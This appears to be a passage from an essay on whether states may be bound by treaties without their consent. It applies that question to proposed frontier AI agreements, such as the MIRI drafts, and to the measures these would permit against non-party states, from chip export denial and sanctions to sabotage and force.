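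Pavel points out that some treaty bodies already vote. The parties to the Montreal Protocol decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, and the International Whaling Commission decides most questions by a simple majority. But a commission member that objects in time to a new catch limit is not bound by it, which weakens the whaling example. Norway objected to the 1982 moratorium and resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

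### Consent that a state would or should have given

Some philosophers keep the idea of consent but do not require a state to have actually given it. The legal philosopher Fernando Tesón argued in 1990 that *hypothetical consent*, what states would agree to in suitable conditions, explains international obligation better than actual consent does. If the coastal holdout had been forced to choose between five stations and none, it would have chosen five. On this view, it has little reason to complain if the others hold it to that choice.

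Álvarez (2016), in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, finds a similar idea in Christiano's suggestion that a coalition of willing states may coerce irresponsible ones into cutting their emissions. Álvarez traces the coalition's authority to the moral value of the goal and to a hypothetical agreement that reasonable states would have reached and none could reasonably reject. The members' actual agreement cannot give them this authority, since the target state took no part in it. The coalition then acts rather like a court, applying the hypothetical agreement to a state that will not accept it.

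Ronald Dworkin gave the classic objection to hypothetical consent in the 1970s. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when he did not know what it was worth. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be absurd to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed on Monday. A hypothetical agreement does not bind anyone. At most, imagining one helps us see whether an arrangement is fair, and then the fairness is the reason to comply.

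The answer also depends on how much the imaginary states know. Suppose the six had to choose a treaty before finding out which of them was landlocked. If all six must pay, each has five chances in six of gaining 3 and one chance in six of losing 3, for an average gain of 2. If only the coastal states must pay, the average gain is about 1.7. A state that cared only about its average result would choose the treaty that binds everyone, but the landlocked state would reject that treaty once it knew it was landlocked. Hypothetical consent can therefore bind either the holdout alone or both the holdout and the landlocked state. To choose between these results, we already need a view about whether it is fair to make the landlocked state pay.

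David Estlund's *normative consent*, which he set out in his book *Democratic Authority* (2008), asks what someone ought to have agreed to. After a plane crash, a flight attendant starts directing the uninjured passengers to help the others. One passenger says that he does not accept her authority. Estlund holds that he must still do as she says:

1. Consent can be void even though someone gave it, as when he gave it at gunpoint.
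2. In the same way, a refusal can be void even though someone made it.
3. A refusal to accept an authority is void if it was morally wrong to refuse.
4. When a refusal is void, the authority is the same as if the person had consented.

This handles the two refusals in the coastal example rather well. If it is wrong for the holdout to leave the work to its neighbours, the rule binds it even though it refused. The landlocked state does no obvious wrong by refusing, so it is not bound.

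The third step is hard to accept because people who wrongly refuse to give up a right usually keep it. If a rich man ought to promise his penniless brother an income and refuses, he has behaved badly, but he has not made a promise. Estlund limits his claim to refusals of authority, and the flight attendant does seem to have authority over the passengers. A simpler explanation for her authority is that the passengers already have a duty to help the injured and will do it badly unless somebody coordinates them. If that is enough, there is no need to treat their refusal as void. Treaties add a complication, since it may be wrong for a state to refuse every plan for dealing with a problem without being wrong to refuse the one proposed.

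### Fair play

H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls proposed the principle of *fair play*, which does not rely on imaginary agreements. When some people bear burdens in a fair scheme, others who benefit from it owe their share. The four builders have each spent 3, and their stations save the holdout 4, so under this principle the holdout must do its part. The landlocked state owes nothing because it does not benefit.

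Robert Nozick objected that people cannot put others in their debt by giving them things they did not ask for. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street for a day. Nozick denied that a resident who has enjoyed listening must give up a day when his turn comes. The holdout could make the same objection about the warnings, which reach its harbours whether it wants them or not.

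The political philosopher George Klosko replied that people owe their share for a good they never chose to receive if nobody can reasonably do without it, its benefits outweigh its burdens, and those burdens are divided fairly. Storm warnings are closer to national defence than to a neighbour's choice of music. This seems a good answer to the holdout, but it works only where the benefit is beyond serious dispute. A government that honestly doubts whether the stations work has a stronger case for refusing to contribute than one that uses their warnings to steer its ships.

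The principle also applies only to a scheme already running. If nobody has built a station, nobody is free riding, so fair play gives no state a duty to go first. A state might also pay its share without accepting the treaty. The four stations cost 12. If the holdout paid a fifth of that, or 2.4, and the builders divided the money, each of the five states would end up 1.6 ahead. The holdout would then no longer be exploiting anyone, even though it had not let inspectors in or agreed to obey the treaty's council.

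### Natural duties of justice

Rawls later relied on a *natural duty of justice*, which people have just by being moral persons, whatever they have agreed to or received. It requires them to support just institutions that apply to them, and to help create such institutions when this would not be too great a burden. In *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, Stilz (2024) uses a duty of this kind to argue that an international body could one day make climate rules without every state's consent.

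Stilz begins with why self-government matters to individuals. People have a strong interest in not living under *alien coercion*, meaning coercion that has no connection with their own judgments and values. She voted for John Kerry in 2004, but because she accepted the American constitution, she did not regard George W. Bush's presidency as forced on her, as she would have if a foreign army had installed him. But this interest has limits. If others stop a man from stabbing someone, he cannot complain that they have imposed an alien will on him. People have a claim to govern themselves only if they are willing to respect the same claim in others and take part in the institutions needed to protect it.

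Stilz argues that peoples have the same right and that it has the same limits. A climate authority would be legitimate, on her account, if it met four conditions:

- It defines and enforces rules of cooperation that are morally required if all individuals and peoples are to govern themselves as equals.
- Its rules meet a minimum standard of justice.
- A qualified majority of representatives of the world's peoples has authorised it.
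- It leaves each people room to arrange its institutions according to its own priorities.

She uses "legitimate" to mean that the authority may make rules and attach serious consequences to breaking them, and that others must not obstruct it. She leaves open whether states always have a duty to obey.

The standard difficulty for natural duties is their lack of *particularity*: a duty to support just institutions does not specify which ones a state must support. If two groups of states propose fair plans for cutting emissions, a state that joins one does no injustice by staying out of the other. Stilz's third condition answers this difficulty, since the majority's decision selects one plan. But it also means that the duty alone does not give any group of states authority over the rest. No existing body clearly fits her description. In the United Nations General Assembly, governments cast the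 votes, including governments that nobody elected. Stilz sets aside whether such an authority is feasible today.

### Aims that states must pursue together

Christiano wants to keep the requirement of consent but limit the reasons for which a state may refuse. He lists five aims that are *morally mandatory* for the international community: keeping the peace, protecting people from widespread human rights violations, avoiding environmental catastrophe, relieving severe poverty and creating a decent system of trade. Nearly all states have endorsed these aims, and none can achieve them alone, so states have a duty to try to cooperate.

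The philosopher Michael Blake objected that a state's obligations to the international community look more like a person's obligations to the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, than like a citizen's to the state. Christiano replied that people may decline to help the Sierra Club because there are many other good causes to choose from, but that nobody may leave the prevention of a global catastrophe to others.

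If cooperation is a duty, it may seem odd to let states refuse at all. Christiano's reason is uncertainty. Nobody knows the best way to end poverty or divide the costs of cutting emissions, so it is useful for groups of states to try different methods. A state may therefore stay out of a treaty on a mandatory aim, or leave it, if it can give an adequate explanation and suggest a workable alternative. The explanation does not have to be correct, only one that reasonable people could accept. He rules out three kinds:

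- *irrational* explanations, which contradict the great majority of scientific opinion
- *unscrupulous* ones, from states that want to free ride or will not bear any share of the burden
- *self-defeating* ones, from states that hold out for a different scheme when this would wreck a scheme that serves everyone's aims

As an example of the third, he imagines people who think a different set of traffic rules would be better and start following it on their own. Their rules might be better if everyone used them, but until then, following them causes crashes.

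If saving lives at sea counts as a mandatory aim, the holdout's refusal is unscrupulous. The landlocked state's refusal is harder to judge. Christiano accepts a "crushing or severely unfair cost" as a reason to refuse, and paying 3 for nothing may well be unfair. But he also condemns states that will not bear any of the burden of a mandatory aim, and gaining nothing is not always an excuse. A rich country gains little by relieving famine elsewhere and may still have to help. The answer also depends on what the 3 is for. Suppose the sixth state lies upriver and the money would stop its sewage from fouling the other five's beaches. It would still gain nothing, but it would be refusing to stop harming its neighbours, and they could reasonably object to paying it to stop.

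The weakest point in Christiano's account is who applies the tests. He says that the community of states must judge whether a refusal is reasonable, but the judges will often be the states that want the treaty, and they can easily mistake disagreement for bad faith. His test for irrationality works when about 97 per cent of well-informed scientists agree, as they do on the human causes of global warming. It doesn't help when experts are divided, or when a government accepts the science but disputes its share of the costs. Christiano also believes that wealth distorts most negotiations. If so, a poor state that rejects a treaty because the terms are unfair will often be right, and threatening to refuse may be its only way to get better ones.

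### Strong states and weak ones

Defenders of consent have this last case in mind when they reply that binding states without their consent lets strong states dominate weak ones. Besson's argument from equality relies partly on the same fear.

According to Pavel, the protection that consent gives weak states is a mirage. She recalls that the United States threatened to reduce access to its market for Brazil, India and other countries unless they accepted the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property. It also threatened to cut aid to countries unless they promised not to hand American personnel over to the International Criminal Court. A small state's refusal counts because states are equal, and that equality cannot itself come from consent.

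These are fair points, but they show only that the right to refuse is weak protection, and removing it would not necessarily make states safer. Krisch found that where governments have bypassed the consent requirement, the result is often a pronounced hierarchy. In 1989, for example, the seven largest Western economies set up the Financial Action Task Force to combat money laundering. It is an informal body whose recommendations are not legally binding. In 2000 and 2001 it named 23 countries and territories outside its membership as uncooperative and urged banks to take special care in dealing with them. By October 2006 all of them had changed their laws or practices enough to come off the list. The campaign probably made money laundering harder, but small places such as Nauru and the Cook Islands had to adopt standards they had no part in writing.

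Pavel can say that she is proposing something quite different, a system of votes among equals with secure rights in place. She accepts that without such rights majority rule would only reproduce existing inequalities of power. But powerful governments would have to agree to the new system, and they have seldom accepted one in which they could be outvoted on matters they care about. They insisted on a veto in the Security Council, for example.

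Christiano has a more basic objection to majority rule. Giving each state one vote would give people in small states far more influence than people in large ones, but giving each person one vote would let large peoples dominate small ones. The Vietnamese, for example, would always lose a joint vote with the Chinese. He also fears that outside majorities would impose laws that do not fit a country's courts, welfare system and traditions, and so damage the institutions that do most to secure justice for its people. He therefore prefers a limited right to refuse over no right at all.

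For most subjects, it seems better not to hold states to rules they refuse. The case for majority rule is stronger where a state's refusal would expose other peoples to serious harm, because requiring every state's consent then also lets one state impose its will on others.

### From a duty to join to a right to use force

Even if one of these arguments succeeds and the holdout ought to build its station, that does not by itself entitle the other four to force it to build. A rich man ought to support his penniless brother, but his neighbours may not break into his house and take the money. They may criticise him and stop inviting him to dinner, as they were already free to do.

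The four builders may likewise end a subsidy to the holdout whether or not it has a duty, so its duty matters only when they want to do something that would otherwise wrong it. Christiano describes consent as giving states a "qualified immunity" from obligations they have not accepted. A state that refuses for a bad reason loses the immunity, and others may then pressure or perhaps coerce it, depending on what is "proportional and prudent". Both conditions matter because losing the immunity removes one objection to coercing a state but gives no reason to think that a particular threat is worth making.

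A successful threat does not show that the state had an obligation to join. The holdout gains 4 outside the treaty and 2 inside, so any penalty above 2 for staying out gives it a reason to join. The landlocked state gets 0 outside and loses 3 inside, so it will join if the penalty is above 3. A tariff that cost each of them 4 would make both sign, and nothing in the treaty's text would distinguish them.

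Whether the threat is proportionate depends on what happens if it fails. If the holdout joined, the other four states would gain 4 in total and it would lose 2. Suppose they threaten a tariff that would cost the holdout 3 a year and each of themselves 0.5. If the holdout gives way at once, the tariff costs nothing. If it does not, the five states together lose 5 every year and still have only four stations. Most of the people who lose their jobs because of the tariff will have had no part in the decision to hold out.

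Who enforces a rule also matters. According to Álvarez, Christiano believes that people have a human right to democratic government but rejects military intervention to install it. An occupied people cannot ensure that its supposed liberators give its interests equal weight. The same worry applies, less strongly, when a coalition forces a country into a treaty, because the country's voters cannot remove the coalition's governments. Stilz requires broad authorisation for all interference, and she counts economic sanctions as interference when they aim to leave a state no reasonable alternative. The law is more permissive than Stilz about trade embargoes, as the Nicaragua case showed. On force, however, it is stricter than Christiano's test, because the Charter's ban has no exception for unreasonable refusals to cooperate.

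The International Court of Justice separated duty from enforcement in a dispute over cod. In 1972 Iceland extended its fishing limits to 50 miles, and Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers there. Iceland refused to appear before the Court, but in 1974, as Pavel notes, the Court told both states to negotiate in good faith over their shares of the fish. Iceland did not have to accept whatever Britain offered, and nothing in the judgment allowed Britain to use its navy to force Iceland to negotiate. The next year Iceland claimed 200 miles and the warships came back, and in 1976 Britain settled largely on Iceland's terms.

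## What proposed frontier AI agreements would do to non-parties

Researchers have drafted some agreements on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, that would explicitly permit their parties to use force against states that don't join. Britain had no such treaty permission when it sent warships against Iceland. No government has adopted any of these drafts.

### Where diplomacy stands

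By mid-November 2026 states had not concluded any treaty limiting the development of frontier AI, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, had agreed to talk. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House announced in September that a new dialogue would meet by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council called them an AI dialogue. Both governments described the talks as an exchange of views on risks and benefits and announced a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents.

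The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share practices for testing advanced models before release. This would not limit what either country may build, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. The White House accord that six American technology companies signed that month is a voluntary arrangement on internal controls and outside auditors, and is not a treaty either.

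The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty meant to bind the states that ratify it. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit how powerful an AI system may be. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it. None was from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia.

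Schwab and colleagues studied jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and concluded that these states, acting alone, cannot write binding treaties that constrain the leading laboratories. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they mapped are in binding law. If an agreement is reached, most governments will probably have to decide whether to accept terms that others have written.

### The limits on training

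The most detailed proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) revises that draft and adds a long commentary. The two texts treat non-parties almost identically and differ mainly in who would govern. Both are meant as illustrations, and the book's draft comes with an admission that its writers are "not well-versed in international law".

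Both drafts measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs while it builds a model. Parties would have to

- prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP
- report runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in advance and submit them to approval and monitoring
- leave smaller runs free

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Companies had already trained models that exceeded the upper threshold, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Parties would also ban research that makes AI more capable, and move every cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor.

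Both drafts define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They presume that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build one. Under the clause on force, non-parties can violate these limits, so the presumption seems to cover them too. A non-party that trained a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 to translate between its national languages would then count as pursuing superintelligence. The head of the agreement's technical body could also immediately lower the limits for thirty days if waiting posed a security risk, and the governing council could then make the change last.

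### What a state outside would face

Suppose State H does not join. It already has a data centre with 2,000 H100s, which could reach the upper threshold in about six days if they worked as efficiently as the sixteen.

Under Article I, each party must "assist, or not impede" other parties' reasonable measures to prevent the development of superintelligence in non-party states such as H. A party need not join a campaign against H, but it may not obstruct one. Article I also reserves to parties the right to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. This covers both the chips H already has and any it might buy. However, the detailed monitoring rules in Articles V and VII bind only parties. If H kept its data centre, the parties would have to rely on pressure or on the clause about force.

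Under Article VI, parties would refuse by default to sell H any AI chips or the machines for making them. They would also need authorisation to sell it other chips made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, which include the processors in modern phones. H would find it hard to buy elsewhere because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines these require. Since AI chips usually last only a few years, H's data centre would gradually become useless.

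H could still rent computing power from monitored data centres in party states. Scher and colleagues mention that parties could also end these rentals and stop H's residents from using AI models over the internet.

The parties would also watch H. Article X encourages but does not oblige them to help detect dangerous AI work in non-party countries, and it promises asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s but are unsure about one with 1,000, so the agencies might miss H's data centre.

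Article XII, on Protective Actions, would work roughly as follows:

1. A party has credible evidence that H is conducting prohibited activities aimed at superintelligence, or imminently intends to.
2. Outside emergencies, the party first tries milder measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
3. If these fail, it may sabotage H's systems by cyberattack, seize the chips, or disable or destroy them by military action.
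4. It publishes a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop.
5. The other parties do not retaliate or treat the action as aggression.
6. The council reviews afterwards whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted.

The action must be a last resort, and the party may not use it to annex territory or change H's government. The party must also limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". But a single party can decide to act without prior approval. If the evidence turned out to be wrong, H would need a friendly party to complain on its behalf, because only parties can use the agreement's dispute procedure. The drafts base these powers on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter.

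A state that joined the agreement and then left would face duties that the agreement does not place on H, which never consented to it. Under Article XV, a party may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice. During that time it must put its large chip clusters and chip-making machines under approved control or make them permanently unusable. After withdrawing, it remains exposed to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond any they readily found in earlier treaties. They want leaving to be difficult because one state's withdrawal could set off a race, but a government that is unsure about joining would then have reason to hesitate.

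### Fifteen seats or two

The book's draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency modelled partly on existing arms-control bodies. Each party has one vote in the agency's conference, which elects ten members of a fifteen-seat council. The other five seats go to the permanent members of the Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. The agency's council decides most questions by majority, and none of the five has a veto.

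In Scher and colleagues' version, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and both must agree to any new decision. They can add members or invite other parties to their discussions. Scher and colleagues argue that a two-member council reflects where power over AI already lies, and that fewer decision-makers can adapt the agreement faster.

The choice between the two versions matters to a state considering whether to join. Under the book's draft, the state would help elect the council and could block any amendment. Under the other version, it could recommend amendments, but the United States and China could adopt their own without its agreement. That version would also require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for any training run between the two thresholds. However, only the council's members would pay the regular budget, whereas the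 book's draft charges all parties.

The council also judges Protective Actions. If a finding of misuse counts as a decision that needs consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, whereas under the book's draft either could be outvoted.

### Why the drafts are concerned with holdouts

Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so a halt has to cover all countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably reach the present frontier in a couple of years. They are less sure how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

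Even a state with few chips could become a problem if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would, in a little over four years, match what a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP achieves today. Chip controls would then have to cover ever smaller machines, perhaps eventually those in people's homes. The drafts therefore restrict research as well as chips.

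Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow the United States and China, some reluctantly. They think that governments will want to join once they understand the danger, and that access to AI infrastructure and security benefits will help persuade them. They propose economic sanctions for states that remain unpersuaded.

The agreement's commentary describes the ability to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states" as a positive incentive to join. One benefit of ratifying would therefore be that H gains relief from measures the agreement itself authorises. As with the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, whether this counts as an offer or a threat depends on what H was entitled to beforehand.

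A non-party can still cooperate with an agreement. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but would be difficult to admit as a party because China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

The strategy assumes that the holdouts are weaker than the coalition. If the United States or China stayed out, the other could not expect to deny it chips or destroy its data centres without unacceptable losses. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement would be viable without both.

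### Other proposals

Before the MIRI drafts, Miotti (2023) proposed the same training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft written with Akash Wasil. The draft has no clause on chip sales to non-parties and does not authorise force. Parties would have to report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the Security Council, apparently wherever it occurred. They could not possess, use or transfer models above the limit, so a non-party could not buy such a model from them or sell them one. Under the draft, the benefits of safe AI should be distributed globally and are not confined to parties.

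Miotti's treaty would enter into force after two ratifications, so two states with no AI industry could bring it into force while every leading developer remained outside. The only measure it provides against those developers is reporting them to the Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Scholefield and colleagues, recommends a conditional treaty instead of an outright ban. Developers above a computing threshold would need audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause their work if the risks were unacceptable.

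In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how such an agreement should end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China join, while some states with significant but much lower capability may not. He expects the parties to press these states to join but specifies no measures against them. He is mainly concerned with what the parties should do if an outsider catches up.

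Finke recommends a five-year term and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He imagines a non-party that has obtained enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and is starting to build the data centre. The fastest such project took about four months, so a party that gave notice when construction began could be free to train larger models by the time the non-party was ready. If no non-party could do this, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

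Concern about non-parties has led a state to leave a treaty before. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002, partly because it wanted defences against "terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks" from people and states outside the treaty.

If the treaty had no withdrawal clause, a party might invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on fundamental changes of circumstances. Finke thinks the article would be relatively likely to apply if an outsider had a realistic chance of overtaking the parties. This seems doubtful. The change must be one that the parties did not foresee, and parties that wrote several clauses about holdouts plainly foresaw them. The article also requires a radical change in the parties' duties, but if H caught up, the duty to stay below 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be the same, though much more dangerous to perform. An explicit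 clause of the kind Finke recommends would be far safer.

The MIRI drafts handle the same situation differently. If H starts building, the parties are supposed to stop it. A party that wants to leave must wait a year and surrender its chips, so leaving would not let it compete.

| Proposal | Parties | What non-parties would face | Terms for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Any state; in force after two ratifications | No measures aimed at them specifically; no trade with parties in models above the limit; reports to the Security Council | Six months' notice |
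| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Any state; fifteen-seat council | Refusal of AI chips by default, surveillance, sanctions and Protective Actions | Twelve months' notice, loss of large chip clusters, continued exposure to Protective Actions |
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China first, then as many states as possible | The same | The same |
| Finke | NATO countries and China assumed | Pressure to join, with no specified measures | Four months' notice |

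### How far the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent

MIRI's drafts borrow heavily from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has about 190 parties. The NPT shows that nearly every state can accept restrictions on a dangerous technology, along with inspections, even when a few powers have a privileged position. But China and France, which both had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992, 22 years after the treaty entered into force. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI agreement might have only a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

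India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT. The treaty does not forbid them to have nuclear weapons, but it limits what parties may do for them. The five recognised nuclear powers may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state make them. Parties may sell nuclear material and equipment for peaceful use to states outside the treaty, provided that inspectors can check what happens to it. This is a precedent for controlling exports to outsiders. The draft AI agreements are stricter, because they would deny chips to non-parties by default, even to a state that promised to admit inspectors.

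States have also made exceptions for outsiders they wanted to trade with. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal association of exporting countries, generally requires buyers not recognised as nuclear-weapon states to open all their nuclear activities to inspection. In 2008 it exempted India, which put its civilian reactors under inspection but kept its weapons. A large country that refused to join an AI agreement might hope for similar treatment.

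The NPT contains nothing like Article XII. To show that states use force against dangerous programmes, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Iran and Iraq were both parties to the NPT, so these cases show that some governments will attack a state suspected of breaking its commitments. The cases are weaker evidence of what governments would do, or accept, against a state that made none. India and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, faced American sanctions after their nuclear tests in 1998, and both kept their weapons.

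North Korea is the closest precedent for Article XV. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, suspended the withdrawal just before it took effect, and announced it again in 2003. Many parties do not recognise the withdrawal. After North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions on it. Scher and colleagues cite this to show that a state can still face measures after leaving a treaty. But the Council acted under its UN Charter powers, which do not depend on the NPT, whereas Article XV would let individual parties act. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the sanctions failed to end the programme.

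Four states outside the NPT, counting North Korea, now have nuclear weapons, but many people still regard the treaty as a success because the number could have been much higher. Such partial success would not be enough under MIRI's drafts, which treat a single superintelligence built by a non-party as comparable to a large-scale nuclear war. The NPT's record makes near-universal membership look achievable, but it gives little reason to think the few remaining states can be stopped.

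## Whether AI measures against non-parties can be justified

State H never joined the agreement, so the parties cannot justify what they do to H by pointing to its consent. Declining to sell H a chip needs much less justification than bombing its data centre, and someone can reasonably accept the first and reject the second.

### Withholding chips

Companies in party states have no general duty to supply H, and their governments may usually forbid them to do so. The main legal obstacle is World Trade Organization law, which generally bans export prohibitions between members. If H is a member, the parties would have to rely on the exception for essential security interests, as the United States did when China challenged its chip controls in 2022.

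Morally, the parties are mostly withholding what is theirs. The draft in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies denies chips to non-parties for "the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". That is a good reason to refuse chips that H could use for a dangerous training run, but a much weaker reason to restrict the processors in phones, or to stop a clinic in H from reading X-rays with a model that runs in a monitored data centre abroad. Because the coalition would control nearly the whole supply, H could not turn to another seller, so each restriction needs its own reason.

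The 2,000 chips that H already has are different, because H paid for them and never accepted the rule in both drafts that reserves such chips for parties. Taking them would need the same kind of justification as seizing any other property in a foreign country.

The drafts also lack an exemption for non-parties that comply, which made the Montreal Protocol's trade bans easier to defend. Suppose H offers to admit inspectors and keep its training runs below the limits, but will not sign because it does not want to endorse Article XII, the clause on force. If the parties still refuse to sell it chips, they are penalising it for refusing to sign, not for any danger it poses. They could remove this objection by selling to any state that accepts the same monitoring as a party.

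### Sanctions to secure a signature

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the revised agreement, recommends going further by banning imports of AI services from non-parties and restricting the raw materials they need for AI hardware. It considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join, and recommends sanctions if inducements fail.

Sanctions meant to get H to join the treaty continue until it signs, even if H is doing nothing dangerous, whereas those meant to stop a dangerous training run can end when the run does. The team still wants H's signature because harmless non-parties cost money to monitor, laboratories in party states could secretly move banned research to them, and even a few expert researchers who emigrate could greatly strengthen a small programme. But H could meet most of these concerns by banning the research in its own law and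 letting inspectors check.

If the parties obtained H's signature in this way, its ratification would be legally valid but would give it little moral reason to comply, as with State E, which ratified the chemical treaty to regain its largest market. H's reason not to build a superintelligence would be the danger to everyone else, and it would have had that reason before it signed. The parties would gain a legal duty on H and access for inspectors, but H's government would have every incentive to evade both.

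Under Christiano's test, much depends on why H refuses. A government that hopes to profit by being the only one still developing frontier AI has an unscrupulous reason and can hardly complain about a tariff. A government that doubts the danger while experts are divided is not irrational in Christiano's sense. Even against a government seeking profit, a ban on H's AI exports would be easier to justify than a general embargo, because most people who lose their jobs in an embargo have nothing to do with AI.

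### What the parties can promise one another

In Article XII, the parties promise not to retaliate against one another's Protective Actions or treat them as provocation. This could make a strike on a small state less likely to start a war between large ones. If the United States destroyed a data centre in a country on China's border, for example, China would already have promised not to respond as though it were the target.

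But parties can waive only their own complaints. H keeps its claim not to be attacked and its right to defend itself, and any allies outside the agreement may help it. An ally inside the agreement would have conflicting obligations. Suppose State J is a party and also has a defence treaty with H. If another party bombs H, the defence treaty requires J to help H, but Article XII forbids J to retaliate. J's promise to the other parties cannot cancel its obligation to H.

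Force against H therefore needs a legal basis outside the agreement. The soundest would be a decision of the UN Security Council, which can find a threat to the peace and authorise force even if nobody has attacked anyone. If H belongs to the United Nations, it has accepted that power. But Russia, Britain or France could veto the decision even if the United States and China agreed. The drafts rely on self-defence to justify force without the Council's approval.

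### Sabotage

Some strategists expect states to sabotage one another's AI projects whether or not a treaty permits it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that no great power will let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence. They describe an escalation from espionage and covert tampering with training runs to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants and, if these fail, strikes on the data centres, though they think strikes would probably be unnecessary. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits this prediction into separate claims, each of which critics have disputed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that mutual sabotage might be the default, but warns that it would be stable only if each side could see and disable the other's projects, and that states could still build a misaligned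 system.

A prediction that states will resort to sabotage does not show that sabotage is permissible. But if sabotage is likely even without Article XII, the article could reduce the harm by making sabotage a last resort and requiring a public explanation. Scher and colleagues likewise say that being explicit about Protective Actions lets them include safeguards against misuse.

The law is less strict about sabotage that destroys nothing. A cyberattack that quietly spoils a training run probably does not count as a use of force, though it still interferes in H's affairs. International law permits some such interference as a *countermeasure*, an otherwise unlawful but non-forcible response to another state's breach of a duty. The parties would have to show that H had breached a duty it owed them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have an international obligation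 to regulate AI. If so, a state that left AI training unregulated might be in breach without signing an AI treaty, much as a state outside the Paris Agreement can breach its customary duty to prevent climate harm.

This is the most promising legal argument for acting against H without its consent, but it is not yet strong. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* acknowledges that the danger is hard to determine precisely, and a duty of care is difficult to apply when states disagree about what needs care. Countermeasures must also be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Corrupting one training run comes much closer to meeting these conditions than destroying the chips or cutting the power to a city.

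### Self-defence against a training run

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers think a state must wait for the attack to begin. Others allow it to act shortly beforehand and rely on the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that supplied rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the ship. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that self-defence must be a response to a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The legal magazine JUSTICE (2026) gives a modern version of this test. Force must be a response to an armed attack or the imminent threat of one, there must be no other means of redress, and the response must not exceed the need.

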